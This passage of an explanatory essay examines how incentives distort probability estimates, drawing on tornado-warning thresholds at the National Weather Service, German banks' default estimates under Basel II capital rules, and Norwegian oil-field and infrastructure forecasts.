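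Miscalibration was a fairly small part of the difference in quality between forecasts. A common measure of quality is the skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the score from always stating the base rate. For next-day forecasts in 2008–10, the National Weather Service scored 47% in the cool season and 36% in the warm season, while The Weather Channel scored 42% and 33%. Most of the skill came from distinguishing wet days from dry ones, and miscalibration lowered the score by a much smaller amount.

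The two studies give little support to the idea that rain forecasters inflate their numbers to avoid blame. The best evidence for it is The Weather Channel's low forecasts in 2004–06, but the editing program explains those about as well as blame avoidance does.

### Tornado warnings and the cost of a false alarm

The stakes are much higher when a forecast sends people to shelter. A National Weather Service forecaster who sees a rotating storm on radar has to decide, usually within minutes, whether to issue a tornado warning. The warning is yes-or-no, so an asymmetric loss affects how much evidence the forecaster requires before issuing one. Two measures track the errors. The detection rate is the share of tornadoes that get a warning, and the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, explains that warning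 for every small storm would catch nearly all tornadoes but produce many false alarms.

For years the National Weather Service leaned towards issuing tornado warnings. Glahn (2005) summarises an analysis which found that forecasters lowered their threshold for warning in the 1990s and caught many more tornadoes with only a small increase in false alarms. In its performance report for fiscal year 2005, the service said that emergency managers and the media found more false alarms "tolerable" in exchange for better detection and longer notice.

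In the spring of 2011, tornadoes killed hundreds of people in the South and in Joplin, Missouri. Many people had come to distrust the warnings. In Birmingham, almost 80% of warnings had been false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Official reviews called for fewer false alarms.

In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) used every warning from 1986 to 2016 to trace what happened next.

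| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned only after touchdown | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

False alarms also fell after 2011. Among tornadoes with advance warning, the average notice dropped from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–16.

Misses went up and false alarms went down, which is what happens when equally skilled forecasters demand more evidence before they warn. Worse forecasting would normally raise both kinds of error. Brooks and Correia checked this with signal detection theory, which separates forecasters' skill (how well they can tell tornadic storms from others) from their threshold (how much evidence they need before they warn). They found that skill stayed roughly constant while the threshold rose.

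Several other facts support their reading. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, hardly changed in 2012. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes explains less than a tenth of the fall in detection. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia found in *NWS Tornado Warnings* that the change came in 2012 in the service's Central region, which includes Joplin, and a year later in the Southern and Eastern regions. But the service also cut the default length of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes around the same time, which accounts for some of the lost detection and notice. Brooks and Correia also inferred the forecasters' priorities from the warnings and did not ask the forecasters themselves.

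They estimate that, at 2011 levels of skill, lowering the false alarm ratio by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two. If 700 of 1,000 tornadoes get one warning each and the false alarm ratio is 75%, there are also 2,100 false alarms. Lowering the ratio to 70% cuts detection to about 60%, leaving 600 warned tornadoes and 1,400 false alarms. The service avoids 700 false alarms but misses 100 more tornadoes, which is a good trade only if a missed tornado is less than seven times as bad as a false alarm.

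Nobody seems to know the right ratio. Brooks and Correia knew of no work estimating these costs. A 2009 analysis by the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter, cited by The Christian Science Monitor, found that a high local rate of recent false alarms significantly increases deaths and injuries, presumably because people stop responding. But in MPR News' *Why are we less likely to get timely tornado warnings?* (2017), Brooks called research on this effect difficult and often inconclusive. The harm from the extra misses is also uncertain. Most of them were weak tornadoes, which rarely kill anyone, and an earlier study by Simmons and Sutter found little benefit from more than 15 minutes' warning.

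### Recent performance

The service's targets have moved in the same direction as its forecasters. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget* (2006) set goals of 76% detection, 74% false alarms and 15 minutes of notice for fiscal years 2008 to 2011. The current goals are 72%, 71% and 13 minutes. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because the service changed how it calculates detection and notice in October 2007.

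Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, reviewed tornado-warning results up to 2022 for the Commerce Department's Inspector General. Since fiscal year 2011, the service had met its false-alarm goal in nine of twelve years but had never met its goals for detection or advance notice. Bewley and colleagues could not determine the cause, but cited Brooks and Correia's explanation. The service did meet its goal for notice for the most damaging tornadoes, about 3% of the total.

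They also found that the published figure for advance notice was misleading. The public definition is the time from the warning to the start of the tornado. The service instead averages the notice over every minute the tornado is on the ground, so a warning issued after the tornado starts can still count as advance notice. A tornado near Dallas in December 2022 had been on the ground for seven minutes before the warning came, and the service recorded 2.65 minutes of notice. This method raised the national figure by 12%, or 0.85 minutes, which implies an average of about eight minutes by the service's method and seven by the public definition. Both averages count tornadoes without a warning as zero.

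The service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to its director, Graham (2026). If it exactly met its current goal, about 2,140 of those were false alarms. Misses in 2026 may have other causes. Morris (2026), in *Kansas and Missouri are surprised by tornadoes after weather service cuts reduce early warnings*, reports that two outbreaks surprised forecasters after the service had lost hundreds of employees. Gerard (2026), in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, describes more storms without warnings in October but argues that the problems are not specifically tied to the cuts of the last two years.

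### Which safeguards helped

Rain forecasts are among the easiest forecasts to check, but The Weather Channel kept no archive of its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from the website every day. With that record, anyone could correct the forecasts, for example by reading a same-day 20% chance of rain as about 5%. Bickel and colleagues calculated that such corrections would have made all three providers' forecasts better than forecasting the base rate every time, at every lead time, though the long-range forecasts would have become much less extreme.

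It is less clear that publishing the results changed the forecasters' behaviour. The Weather Channel's next-day summer forecasts were 6.4 points too high in the first study and 0.6 points too high in the second. But its winter forecasts got worse, and the second study covered many more places. The Weather Channel also continued its policy of avoiding 50% forecasts for almost two years after Bickel and Kim had described it in print.

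These studies also provide little evidence about the effect of fast feedback, since none of them varied it. The nine-day forecasts stayed poor even though their outcomes arrived within nine days, which is very quick compared with most professions, because hardly anyone was using the outcomes to improve the forecasts.

When tornado warnings have separate targets for detection and false alarms, an office can meet one target by doing worse on the other, with no gain in skill. Brooks and Correia recommend setting the two targets together and tracking skill separately from the threshold for issuing warnings. The service's parent agency has told the Inspector General that it will consider evaluating warnings this way.

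A more basic remedy is to estimate the probability first and then decide whether to issue a warning. A hospital that needs an hour to move patients could then act at 10%, while a household that needs two minutes to reach the basement could wait for 40%. It would also be easy to see when an office had changed its threshold, which Brooks and Correia had to infer from years of outcomes. The National Weather Service's parent agency is working on software that would give forecasters a tornado probability as they write warnings. A related model, the Warn-on-Forecast System, moved to the Weather Service as a demonstration in 2025. That March, forecasters in Missouri used the model to alert emergency crews more than two hours before a strong tornado, according to *2025 In a Flash*, a report by NSSL, the government laboratory that developed the model.

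That is one success reported by the system's developers, and there is no comparable record yet of how published tornado probabilities affect misses and false alarms. Separating the probability from the warning decision should work best if the probability comes from a model, or from people who aren't responsible for the warning. An office that had published a 10% probability before a deadly tornado would face much the same questions as one that had issued no warning. Intelligence analysts face similar questions after an attack they rated unlikely. The office's forecasters might then start to inflate the probability instead of lowering the threshold for a warning.

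## Bank default estimates that set capital requirements

A bank can save millions by understating the chance that its borrowers will default. The international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let large banks use their own default estimates to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is money from a bank's shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks can lend it out, but they usually consider it an expensive way to fund loans, so they try not to use more than the rules require.

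### How an estimate sets the capital requirement

Under the 1988 Basel I rules, a bank multiplied each loan by a fixed weight for its category, added up the results, and needed capital equal to 8% of the total. Ordinary loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital whether the borrower was safe or risky. Risky borrowers pay higher interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer them.

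Basel II kept fixed weights as the standard approach but let banks use their own risk models if those models had passed a supervisor's inspection. These banks estimate the probability that a borrower will default within the next year, and the regulators' formula turns that estimate into a weight. For an unsecured €100 million loan, a bank must hold about €6.1 million of capital if its estimate is 0.54%, and about €5.2 million if its estimate is 0.38%. Reporting the lower number frees €0.9 million of capital to support other loans.

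Unlike the board's engineer, who gained only by crossing a gate, a bank gains from every small reduction in its default estimate, because its capital requirement changes gradually. Suppose that understating an estimate by *d* saves the bank *sd*, while the expected cost of getting caught grows like a Brier penalty, η*d*². The net gain is greatest at *d* = *s*/(2η), which is above zero whenever *s* is. A bank that reasons this way will understate all its estimates somewhat, and the estimates won't cluster at a particular number. It will understate them most for the safest borrowers, because the requirement rises steeply at low default probabilities and flattens out at higher ones.

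### The same firm under two sets of rules

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used Germany's changeover to the model-based approach to test whether banks understated risk. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the data adopted it, but they made about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio, so these banks moved their loans over in stages, which could take five years. All the loans in a portfolio moved together and permanently, so a bank couldn't choose which individual loans to move. Banks also reported default estimates for loans that had not yet moved, although those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

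The table compares the two groups of loans at these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012, a period that included a recession and a recovery.

| Average | Estimate does not set capital | Estimate sets capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Weight under the model-based formula | 59% | 49% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The default estimates that set capital requirements were too low by about a third, and they were too low in each of the five years. The estimates that had no effect on capital requirements were slightly too high.

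These averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, one that had already moved its portfolio and one that had not. Both banks were estimating the same quantity, because loan contracts generally treat a default on one loan as a default on all. For the same firm in the same year, the bank whose estimate set its capital requirement reported a chance of default 22% to 29% lower than the other bank did.

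Comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower is useful because it doesn't require knowing the firm's true risk. Whatever makes the firm hard to predict affects both banks. The comparison can't show which estimate is wrong, so the default rates are still needed for that. The waiting estimates are also an imperfect measure of what banks privately believed, because supervisors used them to decide whether to approve a model, which gave banks a reason to make them accurate.

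### The capital shortfall

Behn and colleagues also calculated how much capital the formula would have required if banks had entered actual default rates. They sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported estimate.

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
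|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. The group with the lowest estimates accounts for €24.4 billion of this.

Some of that shortfall is a selection effect rather than a result of the incentive. Sorting loans by their estimates would make even honest but noisy estimates look too low in the first row and too high in the last. But the banks' estimates were too low in the last row as well. A better-controlled test compares estimates for the same firm and classifies firms by the average estimate across their banks. In that test, the understatement was only about 7% larger for a fairly safe firm (at the 25th percentile of risk)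 than for a fairly risky one (at the 75th). The difference is in the predicted direction but much weaker than the table suggests.

### Where banks had more to gain

A bank close to the minimum capital ratio gains most from a low default estimate. Among loans already under the model-based approach, banks with less capital reported lower default estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same firm in the same year. Banks with capital ratios above 16.7% did not understate risk on average. Banks that depended more on income from lending also reported lower estimates.

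The evidence on whether more discretion leads to more distortion is less clear. In the simpler version of the model-based approach, banks estimate only the chance of default, and regulators supply the other inputs. In the advanced version, banks also estimate how much they would lose after a default. Loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights but higher losses, so capital matched risk less well where banks controlled more inputs. But the error in the default estimates was not consistently larger under the advanced version, and in the last three years it was larger under the simpler one. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks with more inputs to choose from may have understated the ones that are harder to check. In their stricter tests, the differences between the two versions were mostly not statistically significant.

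### Interest rates and what the banks believed

A bank also sets an interest rate for each borrower, and it loses money if the rate is too low for the risk. Behn and colleagues inferred interest rates for about 11,800 observations from repayment patterns and firms' accounts. Banks charged more on loans in the model-based portfolios than on other loans, even to the same firm in the same year. A bank that really believed a firm was safer than another bank did would normally be willing to charge it less. Behn and colleagues take the higher rates as a sign that banks knew the risk and left it out of their reports.

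That is good but not conclusive evidence about private estimates. The firm's true chance of default is the same for both lenders, so it can't explain why one charges more, but other features of the loan might, such as worse prospects of recovering the money after a default. "The bank knew" may also mean only that a loan officer doubted the firm's management and added half a point to the interest rate, without recording those doubts anywhere the risk model would use them.

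### Old estimates and new ones

Behn and colleagues followed lending relationships as loans moved to the regime in which default estimates set capital requirements. They found no significant fall in the estimates for existing borrowers, although those estimates should have fallen if staff had simply lowered the numbers once they affected capital requirements.

They then compared the model-based loans that banks had granted in the 12 months before the 2007 reform with those granted in the 12 months after it. In 2009, estimates for the newer loans fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for the older loans did. In 2010, the difference was about one percentage point. Loans still under the standard approach showed no such difference, so a general decline in lending standards before the financial crisis probably doesn't explain it.

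Banks needed permission to change an approved model, so its formula was the same for old and new loans. But some inputs, such as the quality of a firm's management, depended on judgement. Suppose a model assigns a 2% chance of default to firms with weak management and 0.5% to the rest. If loan officers identify 80 out of 100 weakly managed firms, the average estimate for all 100 is 1.7%. If the officers become less willing to record bad news and identify only 40, the average falls to 1.1%. The estimates are now much too low, even though the model and the firms' risk haven't changed.

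Behn and colleagues compare their findings to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Supervisors had tested the models on data from before the default estimates set capital requirements. Once the estimates did, banks had a reason to change which facts they recorded and which firms they lent to, and the old relationship between the models' inputs and defaults no longer held. This can happen without anyone deciding to falsify anything, and training may change an AI model's stated confidence in a similar way.

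The tests don't rule out deliberate understatement. Cutting an existing estimate leaves a visible drop in the bank's records, so a bank trying to avoid detection would set the first estimate low instead, which would produce much the same pattern. The results mainly count against the crudest version, in which someone lowers the estimates on existing loans.

### Other explanations

The most serious rival explanation is a winner's curse. The bank with the most optimistic estimate of a firm's risk is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, and then only its estimate enters the records. This would affect estimates for new loans but not existing ones, which is the pattern Behn and colleagues found. They accept that it may have contributed, but argue that the interest rates are evidence against it being the main cause, since a bank that won loans through optimism should charge less.

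The errors were concentrated in loans granted after the reform, which fits poorly with another possible explanation, that banks pushed for early approval of whichever models were too optimistic. The estimates that set capital were also slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't, despite their worse calibration.

Another possible explanation is that the rules were too rigid. Loan officers may have adjusted interest rates freely but left default estimates alone even when they thought they were wrong, because frequent manual corrections to a model's output could attract a supervisor's attention. Behn and colleagues reply that more discretion seemed to worsen the mismatch between capital and losses, although their evidence on this is weak. Rigidity also doesn't explain why the errors were so often in the bank's favour, or why they were larger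 at banks that were short of capital.

The model-based loans defaulted more than others in both good and bad years. This doesn't fit another possible explanation for their higher interest rates. Banks might charge more for loans that tend to default together, because they make a portfolio riskier even if the average default rate is the same. But such loans should default less than others in good years and more in bad ones.

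The evidence that the capital rules caused the low estimates is strong, because it comes from the same firms in the same years and the errors grew with the bank's stake. There is weaker evidence that banks knowingly understated risk, since it depends mostly on interest rates.

### Banks that share a loan

Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide part of the same loan. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used US supervisory data on 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013 to compare each bank's default estimate with the syndicate's median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

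Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower gave default estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to other banks' estimates. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third.

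Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time to test whether poorly capitalised banks hold little capital because they sincerely see less risk. When a bank's capital ratio was lower than usual for that bank, so were its relative default estimates, which a permanently optimistic outlook can't explain. The relationship was stronger for private companies, where less public information is available to contradict a low estimate. Poorly capitalised banks' default estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks set rates using information they left out of the estimates.

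The study covers only 15 banks and doesn't compare their estimates with actual defaults, so it shows how much the banks disagree but not how accurate their estimates are. Some of the banks were also still in a trial run, in which their estimates did not yet set capital requirements.

Plosser and Santos found that capital had a stronger effect on estimates for riskier borrowers, which seems to contradict the German study, where Behn and colleagues found more understatement for safer ones. Both results supposedly follow from the shape of the regulators' formula. A small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital on a safe borrower, so a bank has more to gain from each cut, but it needs a larger cut to save the same amount on a risky borrower, so it may cut more there. The two studies also measured the effect differently. Understating an estimate by a quarter lowers it by only 0.05 percentage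 points if it is 0.2%, but by a full point if it is 4%. The results may be compatible, but either pattern is only weak evidence for a theory that can explain both.

### Model approval and later reviews

Supervisors approved every model in the German study before banks could use it to set capital requirements, and banks had to validate their models each year, but the estimates were still too low. Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and examined them one at a time, which makes this kind of error very hard to see. If a model gives each of 1,000 firms a 0.5% chance of default when the true figure is 0.7%, the bank should expect seven defaults instead of five. But even if the model were right, chance would produce seven or more defaults about a quarter of the time. Across 50,000 firms, the same error means about 350 defaults instead of 250, which would be far easier to notice.

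Comparing the default estimates of banks that lend to the same firm is a faster audit because it doesn't require waiting for defaults. It fails if all the banks understate risk to the same degree. Plosser and Santos also warn that if banks expect such comparisons, they may report what they think the other banks will report. The interest rates on the loans would be another useful check, and faking them would cost a bank money, but German supervisors did not see them.

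Plosser and Santos point out that the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performed badly. This makes η small in the formula above, so a bank's best understatement is large. Supervisors could build the models themselves, but Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks could still adapt their behavior to the model.

In 2017 the European Central Bank began a much larger check, the Targeted Review of Internal Models, with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. A senior official at France's bank supervisor now argues that this review and later repairs to the models have already dealt with the unjustified variation between banks (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Less variation would be an improvement, but banks could still agree on estimates that are too low. The data in both studies end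 before the review began. Repeating the same-firm comparison on recent loans, and checking the estimates against defaults, would show whether the review and repairs worked.

### Limits on discretion and the capital floor

Basel III, a later set of rules that regulators completed in 2017, restricts how banks estimate risk and sets minimum values for some inputs, including a minimum default estimate of 0.05% for loans to companies. That minimum would have made little difference in Germany, where the lowest group of estimates averaged 0.06% and the actual default rate in that group was 0.53%.

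The output floor is a stronger measure. It prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. Without the floor, a bank that lends only to companies with a standard weight of 100%, and whose models give an average weight of 50%, would need €4 million of capital for every €100 million it lends. With the floor, it needs €5.8 million, and lowering its default estimates further would not reduce that amount.

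The floor removes a bank's reason to understate risk only once the bank has reached it. A bank whose honest estimates imply a risk weight of 90% can still gain by lowering them until the weight falls to 72.5%. A bank at the floor needs the same capital for a safe company as for a somewhat riskier one, so, as under Basel I, it has a reason to prefer the borrower who pays more interest.

Jean-Edouard Colliard uses a theoretical model of how banks choose their risk models to argue that floors can also backfire through the loan market. Banks that hit the floor lend less, which pushes up interest rates. Lending then becomes more profitable for other banks, giving them more reason to adopt optimistic models that let them expand. Total risk in the banking system may rise as a result. The German data support one step in this argument, since banks that adopted the model-based approach increased their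 lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't. It is still unknown whether floors make other banks' estimates worse in practice.

The EU began phasing in its output floor in 2025. The full floor would raise banks' risk-weighted assets by 8% on average, or about €500 billion, by 2033, according to *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025). The rules temporarily soften the floor for some loans. The French supervisor wants permanent relief, but its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements more than the other options under discussion.

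In early 2025 the UK postponed its version of the rules, Basel 3.1, until January 2027. Mok (2026) reports in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* that Barclays faces an increase in risk-weighted assets, while Lloyds expects to benefit.

In March 2026, US regulators proposed that the largest banks calculate credit risk with a single standardised method instead of their own internal models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The proposal has no output floor, and *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) describes the difficult choices this leaves for the EU. On December 1, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). If the rule passes, large US banks will no longer be able to reduce their credit-risk requirements by understating the chance of default. They will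 still have to estimate that chance to set interest rates, and an estimate that is too low will lose them money.

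## Oil-field forecasts submitted for project approval

An oil company that overestimates a new field also loses money, because it has built platforms and pipelines for oil the field never produces. The company therefore has a reason to want accurate forecasts. But the people who write them, like the board's engineer, often want their own project approved, and many have moved to other jobs before production starts.

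Norway's records make it possible to check such forecasts. Before developing a major offshore field, a company must send the authorities a plan for approval that forecasts oil production for every year of the field's life. The guidelines ask for a mean, a low estimate and a high estimate. Output should have a 10% chance of falling below the low estimate and a 10% chance of exceeding the high one, which leaves an 80% chance of falling between them. The forecasts are confidential, but actual output is public. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, the government agency that collects both, let researchers compare the two on condition that they named no field or company.

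### Output compared with the forecasts

*Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020) studied fields approved between 1995 and 2017. For 32 of them, it could compare output over the first four years with a complete forecast made at the investment decision. *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) extended the work to 71 fields that began production between 1995 and 2020. Both studies aligned each forecast with the year production actually started, so the table doesn't count late starts as errors.

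| Share of fields with output | Calibrated forecasts | 32 fields, four years | 71 fields, two years | 66 fields, four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the 80% range | 80% | 31% | under 30% | about 50% |
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% | almost 60% | about 40% |
| Below the mean forecast | about 50% | 84% | not given | almost 70% |

The earlier study probably makes the ranges look narrower than they were. Bratvold and colleagues calculated each four-year range from the yearly ones as if each year's output were independent of the others. But a reservoir that produces less than expected one year tends to do so in other years too, so the four-year ranges should have been wider. The later study mostly used forecasts of cumulative output, which avoid this problem, and still found far too many fields outside the range.

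Over the first five years, output fell about 20% short of the mean forecast. The average gap had closed by the tenth year, but by then companies had abandoned some disappointing fields and invested more in the good ones. Early oil also matters most to a project's value. A companion study, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022), discounted future output by 8.5% a year and found that the first four years' output was worth 24% less than forecast. Including late starts raised the shortfall to 31%.

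The forecasts did not improve. Bratvold and colleagues found that the average shortfall shrank until about 2008 and then returned to its 1996 level, even though the number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting had grown more than sixfold. Nesvold and Bratvold studied more fields and found that the forecasts tended to get worse over the whole period.

The companion study tested whether 16 characteristics of each field, including its size, water depth, reservoir complexity and number of test wells, could predict the forecast errors. None of its statistical models did better than guessing the average error for every field, although engineers often blame poor forecasts on difficult geology or a lack of data. With so few fields, the models could have missed weak relationships, but a strong effect of complex geology would probably have shown up. Project teams also don't seem to know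 which of their forecasts are good. In a 2011 study that Nesvold and Bratvold cite, teams rated 75% of their own forecasts "good" or "excellent", but those forecasts were no better than the others.

### Why honest estimates disappoint after approval

Like the code changes that passed an 80% gate, approved projects can fall short of their forecasts through the selection effect alone. The shortfall depends on how large the forecast errors are compared with the real differences between projects. Suppose half of all proposed fields are worth one unit more than average and half one unit less. Each estimate is one unit too high or too low, with equal probability, which gives four equally common cases.

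| True value, relative to average | Error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

The errors average zero for both good and bad fields, so the estimators are unbiased. But a field gets an estimate of +2 only if it is good, with a true value of +1, and the error is also favourable. If the authorities approve only fields with estimates above +1, every approved field is worth one unit less than estimated.

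The same thing happens with the bell-shaped distributions that statisticians usually assume. Let *m* be the average true value of all proposals, *s* the standard deviation of their true values (a measure of how widely they are spread), and *n* the standard deviation of the errors. Among proposals with a given estimate, the average true value is

*m* + [*s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)] × (estimate − *m*)

The estimates vary partly because the projects differ and partly because of errors. The fraction in square brackets is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. If the errors are as large as the real differences, the fraction is one half, so proposals estimated at two units above average are really only one unit above it on average. If the errors are half as large as the real differences, those proposals are 1.6 units above average, and if the errors are twice as large, they are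 0.4 units above.

The next table shows what happens when *s* and *n* both equal 1 and the authorities approve only the proposals with the highest estimates.

| Share approved | Average estimate | Average true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

A stricter approval threshold selects better projects, but their results also fall further short of their estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove in *Optimism bias in project appraisal* that both results hold under much more general conditions. An authority that responds to shortfalls by demanding higher estimates will therefore see larger shortfalls.

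Even with only three equally good projects, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average if the errors have a standard deviation of 1. When the projects differ, the best one is more likely to have the highest estimate, so the average overestimate is smaller. Smith and Winkler put it at 0.54 when each project is one unit better than the next. That figure comes from their 2007 correction; their original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.

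The remedy, which statisticians call shrinkage, is to replace each estimate with the average true value given by the formula. This requires a record of how much past projects differed and how large the errors were. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Meta, which launches product changes that do well in experiments and then finds that the experiments overstated their benefits.

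### Selection, honest optimism and advocacy in Norway

Selection could explain much of the average shortfall in Norwegian output. The studies can't show how much, because they include only approved fields.

But selection doesn't explain why the ranges were so narrow. Nesvold and Bratvold shifted all the forecasts down to remove the average shortfall, and the share of fields outside the range hardly changed. Fewer fields fell below the low estimate, but the number above the high estimate rose by about as much. Selecting the highest of many honest estimates makes outcomes worse than forecast, but it doesn't scatter them more widely. The forecasters must have either underestimated their uncertainty or reported less than they felt, perhaps to make the project look safe.

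Bratvold and colleagues suspect some deliberate exaggeration, partly because forecasts tended to be more optimistic a few years after oil prices had been low. When prices are low, a field needs more oil to look profitable, so its supporters have more reason to inflate the forecast. However, low prices also make approval harder to get with an honest forecast, which increases the disappointment even without deception. The correlation is also fragile. The oil price explained only 5% of the variation in a smoothed curve of forecast errors in the same year, and 57% with a three-year lag. In the larger data set, the oil price before the decision didn't help predict the errors.

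Other evidence counts mildly against advocacy as an explanation. Small fields are often barely profitable, so their supporters should have the most reason to exaggerate, but the forecasts for large fields were about as optimistic. For 12 fields, Nesvold and Bratvold could compare the forecasts sent to the government with the companies' internal plans, and the two were almost identical. The companies apparently believed the forecasts they submitted, though a project team could still have misled its own headquarters.

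What companies built would be a better test of their private estimates. They choose the capacity of pipes and processing equipment partly from production forecasts, and spare capacity is expensive. If a company regularly built less capacity than its forecasts required, it probably didn't believe them.

### The dispute over public infrastructure

The debate about deception is much fiercer for road and railway forecasts. Since 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and several co-authors have argued that promoters knowingly understate costs and overstate demand to win public money. He calls this strategic misrepresentation. If the errors were honest, he wrote in 2009, "we would expect a less biased distribution of errors in forecasts around zero."

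That inference fails because honest errors average zero only across all proposals. Eliasson and Fosgerau took the official costs and benefits of 461 road and rail projects proposed for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan, treated them as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. With errors of about 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated, and their benefits were overestimated by a similar amount. With errors of 50%, both figures rose to about 30%. Published studies report average cost overruns of between 0% and 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, since promoters may also be lying.

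Peter Love and several co-authors object to the charge for a different reason, arguing that costs often rise because the project changes, for instance when its owner adds a junction or builders find bad ground. In 2018, Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dismissed Flyvbjerg's account as "fake news", and in 2019 Love and others also rejected honest optimism as an explanation. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, accepts that changes of scope and ground conditions matter but sides with Flyvbjerg on the main cause. The usual reply to Love is that such changes are so common that a realistic budget would allow for them. That is a good reason to call the budgets too low, but it isn't evidence that anyone lied.

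Settling each part of this dispute would require different evidence. To measure selection, independent estimators could estimate the costs of a random sample of all proposals, including rejected ones. If the promoters' estimates were honest and unbiased, they should match the independent ones on average across the sample. To measure the effect of having a stake in the project, promoters and people with nothing to gain could estimate the same project, as different banks did for the same borrower in Germany. Even a clear difference might reflect sincere wishful thinking, so proving that promoters lied would require private documents or decisions based on a different number. Testing Love's explanation would require separating the cost of later additions from the cost of the original design.

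A little evidence comes from privately financed projects, where investors can lose money on an overrun. A 2002 review for the UK Treasury found an average overrun of 1% on 11 such projects, compared with 47% on 39 conventional ones. Park attributes the difference to weaker incentives to misrepresent costs, while the review credits the transfer of risk to private companies and more careful preparation. Eleven projects are too few to separate these explanations easily, and the advantage disappeared in Park's later sample, which included only eight such projects.

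### Correcting forecasts from past projects

*Reference class forecasting* corrects a forecast without first working out why it is wrong. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. The forecaster takes a group of comparable past projects, measures how far each outcome differed from its estimate, and uses the distribution of these errors to adjust the estimate for the new project.

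*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote for the UK Department for Transport, includes data on 355 past rail projects. Half of them cost no more than 19% above their basic estimate, and 80% cost no more than 60% above it. So if engineers estimate £100 million for a similar railway, a budget of £119 million has about an even chance of being enough, and one of £160 million about an 80% chance. The percentage added to the estimate is called an uplift. According to the report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough to be useful.

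Nesvold and Bratvold tried three ways of correcting forecasts for Norwegian oil fields. The simplest multiplied each company's mean forecast by factors calculated from other fields. For cumulative output in the early years, the factors were about 0.3 for the low estimate, 0.8 for the mean and 1.2 for the high estimate. A mean forecast of 10 million cubic metres would become 8 million, with an 80% range from 3 million to 12 million. Another version also used the companies' own low and high estimates, but this barely improved the results.

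The third correction replaced the company's yearly forecast with a curve based on 19 abandoned fields, scaled to the total oil the company expected to recover. It therefore relied on the company's experts for the total but not for how quickly the oil would come out.

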